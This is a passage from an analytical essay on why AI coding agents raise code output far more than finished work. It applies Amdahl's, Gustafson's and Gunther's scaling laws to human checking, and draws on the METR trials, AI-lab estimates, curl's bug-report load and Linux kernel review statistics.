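The contrast between 180% more commits and 30% more releases is slightly unfair, because only the commit total includes agents that work on their own. The release total excludes them because they cannot publish a release directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. The gain in releases was 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero among adopters of the two other agents compared, although different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool.

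If a 30% increase in releases is a speedup of 1.3, the human share is at most 77%. But releases vary in how much work they contain. A developer who puts twice as many improvements into each release has finished more work without releasing more often.

The biggest drop in the table comes between lines and files, before a colleague has seen anything. AI tools tend to write wordier code, so some of the extra lines probably weren't extra work. The drop from pull requests to projects is also hard to interpret as a delay, because somebody who does twice as much for one project is still working on one project.

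Review by colleagues, final testing, integration and the decision to publish all come after a pull request is opened. The developer-level table counts pull requests opened, not merged, so it doesn't measure output immediately after review. Across the public part of GitHub, where these developers share their code, the number of merged pull requests began growing much faster in early 2025, so review cannot have held back all the extra code. Much of the gain is lost between opening a pull request and releasing the software, but the data don't show that human checking is the cause.

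Demirer gave Eastwood a broader explanation in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. He said some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people must complete because AI does them badly. This work isn't specification or checking, and a more capable agent could take it over without any change to the rules on review.

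The working paper also fits a model to the decline. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort, and a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one can replace the other. At zero they are needed in fixed proportions, and higher values make replacement easier. If AI multiplies the incoming work by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by the factor

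[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly output responds to the incoming work. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the expression becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's formula with θ as the improved share. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With that θ, Amdahl's formula would limit the increase in a stage's output to a factor of four, but the lower σ limits it to a factor of 1.59, however much code arrives.

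The fitted limit is stricter than Amdahl's because the model does not let people move the time they save on coding to later stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang acknowledge that developers would do so in practice. They fitted both parameters to the autocomplete figures alone, and because the model assumes a human bottleneck at every stage, it cannot be used to test whether one exists. The model underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds when applied to agents that work alongside the developer. They conclude that these agents also help at stages after writing code. If so, the human share of those stages is shrinking.

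Weak demand is another possible reason for small gains in finished work. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may have no more time for apps than before, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* cannot separate the two explanations. If users' attention is the limit, faster checking would not increase use, and it might not even increase the number of apps, since developers have little reason to rush out a release that few people want.

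### Trials with experienced programmers

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because they compare the time for similar tasks with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the METR trial that Liang cites, randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI use. The developers had worked on the projects for an average of five years. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

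Here 1/S is 119%, so it sets no useful upper limit on the human share. Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent a smaller part of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions, reviewing output, waiting for the AI or doing nothing. Specification and checking took time, as the analogy predicts, but waiting is part of the run time a, which faster tools would reduce. The results describe the tools of early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

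METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken literally, these estimates imply speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, so the human share would be at most 82% and 96%, respectively.

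METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it. AI speeds up such tasks tenfold, so leaving out even a few can lower the average speedup considerably.

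Working with several agents also made the timing unreliable. Developers would start an agent on one task and work on another until it finished, which made it hard to record how long either task took. Elapsed time overstates the human effort per task when work overlaps like this, and hours of active work are difficult to divide between tasks. A study of the human share therefore needs to record both elapsed time and active hours.

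METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't select. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would make it harder for developers to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to participate. METR also plans to analyse transcripts of agents' work automatically. Transcripts would show when a person gave an instruction or corrected an agent, but time spent reading results may leave no trace.

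### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI use it heavily in their own research and often report how much of their code it writes. That share can differ greatly from the share of project time AI saves. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with four spent writing code, four running an experiment, and two deciding what to test and judging the result. If AI writes 100% of the code instantly, the project still takes six days, which is a speedup of 10/6, or about 1.67.

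An increase in code is no better as a measure of finished research. If treated as a speedup, Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person would mean that the human share is at most 12.5%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, estimated what the figure implies for researchers' output, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. If research also needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of research, and therefore of code, so an eightfold increase in code would be impossible.

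The proportions must therefore have changed, unless coding originally took at least seven-eighths of the time. Kwa first uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, as Catalini and colleagues do, so extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Researchers' output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, which is more than the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when half the job is not sped up. The result changes little if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. But it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

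Both assumptions are doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers working with AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase from eightfold to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, and in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. His overall guess is about 2.5, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Converting 2.5 into a 40% limit on the human share would be a mistake, because the estimate depends on an assumed division between coding and other work.

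Anthropic's own assessment in April 2026 was lower. In the document accompanying its model Mythos Preview, as quoted by Kwa, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress and said it was mainly in engineering, not research judgement. Like the code count, this assessment is self-reported, and Anthropic has not published the method behind it.

The two estimates may be compatible, because they measure different things. Progress in AI also depends on compute, the processing capacity available for training and testing models. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

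(researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays fixed, making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up progress by only 1.77 times. They would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for progress to double. Limited compute can therefore keep the acceleration small, even if people check everything instantly.

Self-reported gains are generally higher. In a company survey in March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic staff was four times their previous output. Such estimates call for caution, because participants in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff, however, have far more practice with these tools than those participants had.

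Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, examined the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of contributors' working days, the output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours, which is a speedup of more than 3 for someone working eight hours. But the estimates come from AI models and cover the most productive days, and a change merged on one day may include work from earlier days.

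Even an accurate speedup for a whole research project would leave the human share uncertain. In the ten-day example, a speedup of 1.67 means that the human share is at most 60%, but people account for only two of the original ten days, or 20%. The sped-up project takes six days, and the experiment takes up the other four. Without any human work, the project would still take four days, and only a faster or smaller experiment could shorten it further.

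## When the job grows with the number of agents

In 1988, Gustafson objected that people with bigger machines take on bigger jobs. He drew on results from Sandia National Laboratories, the US government lab where he worked. A computer there with 1,024 processors had just produced speedups of more than a thousand.

### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson observed that people given a bigger computer usually run a more detailed problem and wait about as long as before. Someone simulating a bending beam, for example, divides the beam more finely. Gustafson therefore proposed holding running time constant instead of problem size. At Sandia, the part of the work that could run in parallel grew with the problem, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stayed about the same.

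To derive his formula, set the time the job takes on N processors at 1, and let s′ be the share of that time that goes on serial work. During the remaining 1 − s′, all N processors are busy. A single processor would need just as long for the serial work, but N times as long for the rest. Its total time is therefore the speedup:

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N

Gustafson credited this formula to his colleague E. Barsis. If s′ is 10%, ten processors give a speedup of 9.1, a hundred give 90.1 and a thousand give 900.1. Each added processor increases the speedup by 0.9, so it has no upper limit.

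Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, compared the two ways of measuring on three simulations.

| Simulation | Speedup, same problem | Speedup, problem enlarged with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Surface waves | 637 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Strain in a beam | 502 | 1,019 |

For the first column, they used problems small enough to fit into one processor's memory. The beam calculation took 4.5 hours on one processor and 32 seconds on all 1,024. With the work split 1,024 ways, each processor had only two small pieces of the beam to calculate, and exchanging data took about a third of the 32 seconds.

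The enlarged beam had two million pieces. No single processor had enough memory for it, so nobody could time the one-processor run needed to measure the speedup of 1,019 directly. Gustafson and colleagues instead measured how much time the 1,024 processors lost to communication and duplicated calculations, and worked out that one processor would have needed about 20 years. The enlarged job took more than a week on the full machine, far longer than the original 4.5 hours, because a finer division needs more rounds of calculation before the answer settles. Running time therefore doesn't always stay constant when the problem grows, even when the processors are 99.5% efficient, as they were here.

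The results won a prize from Alan Karp, who had challenged researchers in 1985 to show a speedup of at least 200 on a real scientific program. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a technical report from May 1988, newspaper stories suggested that Sandia had disproved Amdahl's law.

### Why the two formulas agree

If a job on 20 processors is "10% serial", Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 18.1 and Amdahl's gives 6.9. The results differ because each formula takes the 10% from a different total. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the original work on one processor, while Gustafson's s′ is the serial share of the time on 20.

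If the job takes an hour on 20 processors, the serial work takes six minutes. The other 54 minutes keep 20 processors busy, so one processor would need 1,080 minutes for that part and 1,086 for the whole job. Six minutes out of 1,086 is 0.55%. In general,

s = s′ / (s′ + (1 − s′)N)

With s = 0.55%, Amdahl's formula also gives 18.1.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, used this conversion to argue that the two laws are the same law written in two ways. He also warned that Gustafson's version makes it look as if N could grow indefinitely without penalty, when in fact s′ depends on N. In the ten-hour job with one sequential hour, s′ is 53% on ten processors and 92% on a hundred. Anyone who measured 53% and put it into Gustafson's formula with N = 100 would predict a speedup of 48, but the true speedup for that job is 9.2. Shi recommended calculating with times instead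 of percentages, which avoids the confusion.

Gustafson's results were therefore consistent with Amdahl's law, and they gave evidence that the serial fraction s shrinks when people enlarge their problems. For the beam, s fell from about 0.1% of the original work to about 0.0005% of the enlarged work, because the serial time barely grew. A person's checking time may grow more as the work expands.

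### How fast checking grows

Suppose the person with forty supplier contracts now has N such sets, and gives one set to each of N agents. The same 30 minutes of specification serves them all, and the agents work simultaneously for 120 minutes. Checking one set takes 45 minutes, and checking N sets takes 45 × N^g, where the exponent g describes how fast checking grows with output. Doing everything alone would take 480N minutes, so

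elapsed speedup = 480N / (30 + 120 + 45N^g)

| Growth of checking | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (none) | 2.5 | 24.6 | 246 | 2,462 |
| g = 0.5 (square root) | 2.5 | 16.4 | 80 | 305 |
| g = 1 (in proportion) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| g = 1.5 (faster than output) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

If g is below 1, the speedup keeps rising, although at g = 0.5 doubling it eventually takes four times as many agents. At g = 1, the speedup again has a ceiling, 480/45, or 10.7. If each set also needed its own 30 minutes of specification, the ceiling would drop to 6.4 and the speedup would be T/(h + a/N), the same as for a single set shared among N agents. Gustafson's reply therefore applies to delegated work only if human time grows more slowly than output.

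In an eight-hour day, specification and the agents' run take 150 minutes, which leaves 330 for checking. That is enough for seven sets at g = 1 and 53 at g = 0.5. At g = 0, only the number of agents limits the number of sets.

Checking takes constant time when the person needs to look at only one thing, however much work went into it. An engineer who reads the greatest strain in a simulated beam takes about as long whether the simulation divides the beam into two thousand pieces or two million. The time to check delegated work is nearly constant if many agents attempt the same problem and a test picks the best attempt, or if the person needs to check only a sample of fixed size.

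Checking grows more slowly than output when later results resemble earlier ones. Suppliers often use standard clauses, and a person who has decided once whether a clause conflicts with the regulation will recognise it in the next set. The square root in the table is only illustrative, and the true exponent would depend on how varied the contracts are.

When every result is different and somebody has to read each one, it is natural to assume that the job grows in proportion to the number of agents. It can grow even faster if the results also have to fit together. Ten agents changing the same program produce 45 pairs of changes that might conflict, and a hundred produce 4,950. In the last row of the table, the speedup peaks at 3.8 with four agents, and with a hundred the person might almost as well do everything alone. Surfing Complexity was describing this danger when it predicted that coordination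 would become the bottleneck.

### Bug reports to curl

The curl project has faced roughly proportional growth in its review work. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. A security team of seven handles reports of vulnerabilities, which are errors that an attacker could exploit. Outsiders can use AI tools to write these reports in large numbers, but the team has to assess them one at a time. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, which amounts to between 1.5 and 12 hours of human work per report.

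During 2025 many of these reports were worthless. curl was paying rewards for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit reports on the chance of being paid. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a form that made people declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Banning people didn't help much either, since they could open a new account the next day. In early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

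The reports then got much better, but the workload still grew. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that 15–16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI, and that many more of the rest described ordinary bugs. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) counted more than one a day by late May, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month the team received 18, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compared to two months' worth of reports two years earlier.

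At one report a day, his earlier estimate implies between 10 and 84 hours of human work a week. That is a rough guide, because he made the estimate before the reports became longer and more accurate. Accurate reports probably take more time, because somebody has to fix the vulnerability, find out when it entered the code, and publish a description for users. In the contracts example, a higher acceptance rate saves the person time because accepted results replace work they would otherwise have done, whereas a correct report to curl adds unplanned work.

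The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote that the maintainers returned to reviewing proposed features, improving the documentation and working on neglected code. He gave no figures, but his account is good evidence that checking reports had displaced other work. The flood of reports he feared on reopening did not come. The team received seven in the first week of August, one of which described a new vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Even so, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, reported that the team paused its assessments again a few days before the September release.

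curl differs from ordinary delegation in one important way. Someone who delegates contracts also has to check the results, and will stop adding agents when another result is no longer worth the effort. People who send reports to curl leave the checking to the maintainers. They have little reason to stop, even when another report costs more to assess than it is worth.

### What the added work is worth

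The scaled speedup counts every added task as worth as much as the first. If the nine additional sets of contracts were each worth only half as much, the effective speedup for ten agents at g = 1 would fall from 8 to 4.4.

There is reason to expect added work to be worth less than work the person would have done anyway. The value of a set of contracts can be measured by the working time the person would give up to have it done. The person would have done a set worth more than 480 minutes without AI, and a set worth less than the 75 minutes of human time it takes to delegate isn't worth doing even now, so the tasks that agents make worthwhile lie between these limits. If their values are spread evenly over that range, the average set is worth 277.5 minutes and takes 75 minutes to delegate, a gain of 202.5 minutes. Delegating a set that the person would have done anyway saves 405 minutes, twice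 as much.

This argument fails if the person skipped a task for a reason other than the effort required, such as not knowing how to do it. It also concerns averages, and a few of the added tasks may be very valuable. In May 2026, Stenberg noted that all the vulnerabilities found in curl in the last few years were of low or medium severity, and that the last serious one dated from October 2023, which suggested that the extra reports were uncovering minor problems. But the release planned for 14 October fixes 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough that the team brought the release forward. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), it is only the third high-severity vulnerability since 2021. The typical extra report may not justify the time it takes, but the maintainers can't know which reports matter until they have assessed them.

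Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done as a result. In almost every kind of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Gustafson had seen the same pattern in people who got bigger computers.

The staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, additional tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also examined records of its coding agent and classified 8.6% of the tasks as fixing "papercuts", small annoyances that people normally put up with.

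Taken as shares of output, these answers imply that about 16% of what the staff produced was new work (27% of 59%), which would be about half of the 50% increase. If the new work were worth nothing, the gain would be 26%, and if it were worth half as much as other work, the gain would be 38%. The calculation is crude because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points, and employees had to guess what would have happened without Claude. They also did not answer anonymously, and those enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

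The survey also doesn't show how fast checking grew, because Anthropic didn't ask how long it took. More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some spent more time on certain tasks with Claude than without it, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

The coding agent's records are slightly more encouraging. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while estimated task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Human effort may therefore have grown more slowly than output. But the number of messages reflects how often people gave instructions more than how long they spent reading the results.

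### Weak links and substitution

Even when every added task is worth doing, more of one kind of work may not make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the scarce kind a weak link. Charles Jones and other economists have used this idea to argue that AI could automate a large share of the economy without causing explosive growth, because the tasks that are hard to automate would limit total output.

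How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. Suppose people spend a share f of their time on tasks that AI makes k times faster, and can move the time they save to whatever needs it most. With the same total working time, output then grows by the factor

[(1 − f) + f × k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and the expression becomes Amdahl's formula, 1/((1 − f) + f/k). The expression is undefined when σ is 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches k^f, the Cobb–Douglas case that Kwa used for research. The model that Demirer, Musolff and Yang fitted to programming gives smaller gains for the same σ, except when σ is 1, because people in it cannot reallocate the time they save.

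If AI speeds up half of the work, the results are as follows.

| σ | That half 10 times faster | That half 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

The table reflects where people's time goes. With fixed proportions and a tenfold improvement, people spend 91% of their time on the half of the work that AI has not sped up, because they need as much of it as of the other half. When σ is 2, they spend 91% of their time on the half that AI has sped up and largely do without the rest. For any σ below 1 there is still a ceiling, but it can be much higher than Amdahl's. If 1% of the work resists automation, as in Catalini and colleagues' example against runaway growth, the ceiling is 100 at σ = 0 and 10,000 at σ = 0.5. How severely a weak link limits the work therefore depends on σ, which is hard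 to measure.

Within a single task, little can replace checking. If a company needs a reliable list of conflicts in its contracts, a second unreliable list can't replace it. Across a whole workload, people have more choice because they can do more of the work that is quick to check. Anthropic's staff did this deliberately. One of them praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", and many kept strategic decisions and difficult design for themselves.

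This kind of substitution raises output, but it also changes what people produce. For a company testing ideas for a new product, twenty rough prototypes may well be worth more than one polished design. But for a company that relies on curl, extra features don't make up for an unrepaired vulnerability.

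## Dividing review among several people

So far we have assumed that one person does all the checking. A company with too much AI work to check can add reviewers, since ten people can read ten sets of contracts at the same time. The serial steps in a program can't be divided among processors this way, because each step needs the result of the one before. The time saved by adding reviewers depends on what they have to check.

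### What reviewers can share

Independent results are easy to divide among reviewers, because each reviewer can judge a few of the ten sets of contracts without knowing what is in the others.

Checking whether results fit together is harder to share. When ten agents have changed the same program, a single reviewer reads both changes in all 45 pairs that might conflict. If two reviewers take five changes each, only 20 pairs fall within one person's share, and nobody has read both changes in the other 25. With five reviewers taking two changes each, 40 of the 45 pairs are split between two people. To check the split pairs, somebody has to read more than their share or the reviewers have to talk to one another.

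Deciding what is wanted is almost impossible to divide among several people. They can discuss what counts as a conflict with the regulation, but they must agree on one answer before anyone can apply it, and a discussion usually takes longer than one person deciding alone.

Responsibility for the result is also hard to share, because five people who read the same list may each rely on the other four. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system with thousands of contributors, deal with this by making a named person responsible. The kernel's documentation has included rules on AI tools since version 7.0, according to CNX Software's *Linux 7.0 Release* (2026). Contributors may use the tools, but whoever submits the code must review it and take responsibility for it, and only a human may sign it off.

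### The best number of reviewers

Let R be the number of reviewers, including the person who wrote the specification, and let k be the time that each added reviewer costs in coordination. If the checking divides evenly, then

elapsed human time = u + c/R + k(R − 1)

For the ten sets of contracts, writing the specification takes 30 minutes and checking takes 45 minutes a set, or 450 minutes in total. Suppose each added reviewer needs a five-minute conversation with the person who wrote the specification, and these conversations happen one after another.

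| Reviewers | Elapsed human time (minutes) | Total human work (minutes) | Human work per set (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 480 | 48 |
| 2 | 260 | 490 | 49 |
| 5 | 140 | 520 | 52 |
| 9 | 120 | 560 | 56 |
| 10 | 120 | 570 | 57 |
| 20 | 148 | 670 | 67 |
| 90 | 480 | 1,370 | 137 |

Review is fastest with nine or ten reviewers. The tenth shortens everyone's checking from 50 minutes to 45 but adds five minutes of coordination, so the total time stays the same. In general, the best number is close to the square root of c/k. Being somewhat off makes little difference, since five reviewers take only 20 minutes longer than nine. But ninety reviewers take as long as one, because coordination uses up all the time saved.

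The result depends heavily on the coordination time, k. If k were one minute, 21 reviewers could finish in 71 minutes. If it were 20 minutes, the best choice would be five reviewers, who would take 200 minutes. Even with no coordination, the 30 minutes of specification would remain, so extra reviewers can't make the human part more than 16 times faster.

Adding reviewers shortens the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the hours of human work per task. Including the 120 minutes the agents need, the batch takes 600 minutes with one reviewer and 240 with nine. One person would need 4,800 minutes without AI, so the elapsed speedup rises from 8 to 20. The speedup in working time falls from 10 to 8.6, because nine people spend 560 minutes in total on work that one could do in 480. The working-time speedup can never exceed 10.7, since somebody has to spend 45 minutes on each set.

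A company that wants faster delivery or more total output can get past the limit of one person's checking time by hiring more reviewers. But it could also raise its output by hiring before it had agents. The gain specific to agents is more output per hour of human work, and extra reviewers do not raise the limit on that.

The table's figures are also based on everyone talking only to one person, which keeps coordination time low. If each of ten reviewers has to talk to each of the other nine, and five pairs talk at a time, the conversations still take 45 minutes but occupy all ten people throughout. The total rises to 930 minutes, or 93 a set, nearly double what a single reviewer would need.

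### Why adding people can slow a job down

Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, has a formula that allows for this kind of decline. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, calls it the Universal Scalability Law. For N processors,

speedup = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The term with s represents contention, the time processors spend waiting for something only one of them can use at a time. This s is Amdahl's serial fraction, and if κ is zero the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The term with κ represents the time spent keeping data consistent. When several processors keep copies of the same data and one changes its copy, the others have to update theirs. Each processor may need to exchange data with every other, so this term grows roughly with the square of N.

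For large N, the denominator therefore grows faster than the numerator. The speedup peaks when N is about √((1 − s)/κ) and then declines, whereas under Amdahl's law it never declines as N increases.

The reviewer model is the same formula, with s = u/(u + c) and κ = k/(u + c). For the contracts, s is 6.25% and κ is about 1%, so speed peaks at 9.5 reviewers. Ten reviewers do the human part four times as fast as one, and ninety are no faster than one. Without the consistency term, ten would be 6.4 times as fast and ninety 13.7 times.

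Gunther showed that the law also describes machines that share one repairman, if they all break down together and each repair takes longer when more machines are waiting. Machines that break down at different times wait less, so this is a pessimistic case. Similarly, reviewers lose less time if they don't all take their questions to the same person at once.

Several writers have applied the law to organisations. Nygard (2018), in *coherence penalty for humans*, extended the overhead of consistency to people who need a shared view of their work. Colyer (2015), in *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations*, advised growing companies to involve as few people as possible in each decision, which amounts to keeping κ small. Hale, in *Work Is Work*, counted code review among the shared resources that people wait for, and warned that new members can eventually lower an organisation's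 total output. This advice is sensible, but s and κ are hard to measure for a real team because a company can't repeat the same project with different numbers of staff, the way an engineer can run the same program on 1, 10 and 100 processors.

### Brooks's law and later studies

Gunther compared his consistency term to a claim by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360. Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New people have to learn the project from those already working on it, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the team.

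Lateness matters in this argument because it leaves little chance to recover the time spent teaching newcomers. Suppose 45 minutes of checking remain when a second reviewer arrives, and the first has to stop for 30 minutes to explain the job. They then share the checking and finish after 52.5 minutes, later than the first would have finished alone. If 450 minutes of checking remained, they would finish after 255 minutes, 195 minutes sooner than the first would have alone.

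Later studies have mostly tested a weaker claim, that each person produces less in a larger team. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, found support for it in over three million commits from 201 open-source projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. After allowing for how much developers edited one another's code, they estimated that a team twice as large produced 22–30% less per member.

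Such a team still produces 40–56% more in total. If the same rate held over a wider range, a team ten times as large would produce about three to four times as much. Returns diminish steeply, but total output does not decline in the way Brooks and Gunther described. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity, and small teams of the same size differed enormously. The more a team's members worked on code that others had written, the less they produced, which fits the idea that work on interdependent parts is harder to share.

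*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) reached the opposite conclusion, that output in open-source projects grows faster than the number of contributors. It sampled projects at random, whereas an earlier study that found diminishing returns had chosen 58 of the most popular. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) found that output also grew faster than the team in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect weakened beyond ten people. These teams did better when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from the rest.

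Gote and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to poor data and unrepresentative samples. But they counted everyone who had recently contributed code as a team member, and large projects attract many people who contribute once and leave. These people lower average output without slowing anyone down, which weakens Gote and colleagues' own result. All these studies measure how much code people write, so they are only indirect evidence about sharing review.

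### Expertise and disagreement

In the reviewer model, all reviewers are interchangeable, but often only a few people can judge the difficult cases. Suppose the person who wrote the specification has to do a fifth of the checking personally, because nobody else understands those clauses. That adds 90 minutes to the part that can't be shared. The best number of reviewers is now eight or nine, and they need 200 minutes instead of 120. Even if coordination took no time, the batch would still need 120 minutes of the expert's attention, so the human part could be at most four times faster, compared with 16 times before.

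Reviewers may also disagree. If they read different sets, one may accept a clause that another would have called a conflict, and nobody will notice that the final list is inconsistent. Having two people read every set reveals these differences. If each reviewer judges 90% of the doubtful clauses correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 18% of those clauses and both be wrong about only 1%. In practice, they would probably both be wrong more often, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things.

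Double reading adds far more human work than elapsed time. It doubles the total checking from 450 minutes to 900. With 13 reviewers, the elapsed human time is 159 minutes, only 39 minutes longer than before, but human work per set rises from 56 minutes to 105. These figures exclude the time needed to settle disagreements, which someone must have the authority to decide.

### Review of the Linux kernel

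The Linux kernel divides review through a hierarchy. Developers email each proposed change, called a patch, to a mailing list for the part of the kernel it affects, where others can comment on it. A maintainer, a senior developer responsible for that part, then accepts or rejects it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, makes the final decision on everything, as *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) explains. According to *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?* (2018), other developers also check each maintainer's collection of accepted patches for conflicts before it goes to Torvalds.

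This system handles a large volume of work. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the version released that February. Version 7.2, released in August, had 16,418 changes from a record 2,652 developers, according to BayLibre, a company that contributes to the kernel.

Corbet's figures also suggest that kernel developers spread the work of reading patches across more people than the responsibility for them. In version 6.19, the ten most active reviewers accounted for about 15% of review credits, while ten maintainers accounted for 35% of the sign-offs on other people's patches. One of those maintainers, Jakub Kicinski, signed off 991 patches in a 70-day cycle, or about 14 a day. Sign-offs are concentrated partly because only a few people can add patches to each official collection.

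A shortage of experts limits how far developers can share the reading. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines the mailing list for memory management, a central part of the kernel. The list's traffic rose from 17,108 emails in 2015 to 49,855 in 2025. In a sample of 1,633 patches from 2024, 53% received no review, and maintainers responded to only 23%. Reviewers may still have read some patches that got no reply, because they can answer a whole series in one message.

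Only 21.5% of the patches in the sample needed work reserved for maintainers, such as merging. The rest of the work could in principle go to others, yet maintainers wrote 36% of all replies. Lin and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is a lack of experts. In a separate sample of replies from the past decade, 40% were mainly about a patch's design, and judging design often takes detailed knowledge of that part of the kernel. Many developers also lack the confidence to review complex patches outside their own area. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on kernel bugs, likewise cites earlier findings that maintainers' workloads were highly unequal and that adding co-maintainers brought less than proportional gains.

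The long discussion after the first reply causes more of the delay than the wait for that reply. About 70% of the sampled threads received a first reply within five hours, but the median discussion had nearly 11 replies, and Lin and colleagues note that a patch often takes more than a year from proposal to completion. Confirmed security vulnerabilities move much faster, usually taking hours or days.

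In 2026 the load rose further, partly because of AI. In April, Kicinski (2026), who maintains the kernel's networking code, reported in *netdev development stats for 7.1* that the networking list was receiving 318 messages a day. That was 21% more than for version 6.18, but maintainers had accepted only 1.6% more changes, so messages per accepted change had risen from about 11 to 13. The share of changes reviewed by someone from a different company than the author had fallen to 42.9%, the lowest on record. The average over the year to 29 March was 53%, according to the list's statistics (netdev, 2026).

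Much of the extra work came from people who were new to the kernel. The list had 81 more authors than during version 6.18. People who had no accepted change yet, or whose first was less than three months old, accounted for 59 of the increase. Kicinski wrote that newcomers need much more guidance and that AI makes it easy for them to produce "plausible but incorrect code". As Brooks would have expected, new contributors add to the experts' work before they can take over any of it. Maintainers were also spending about half their time trying to disprove problems reported by AI reviewers.

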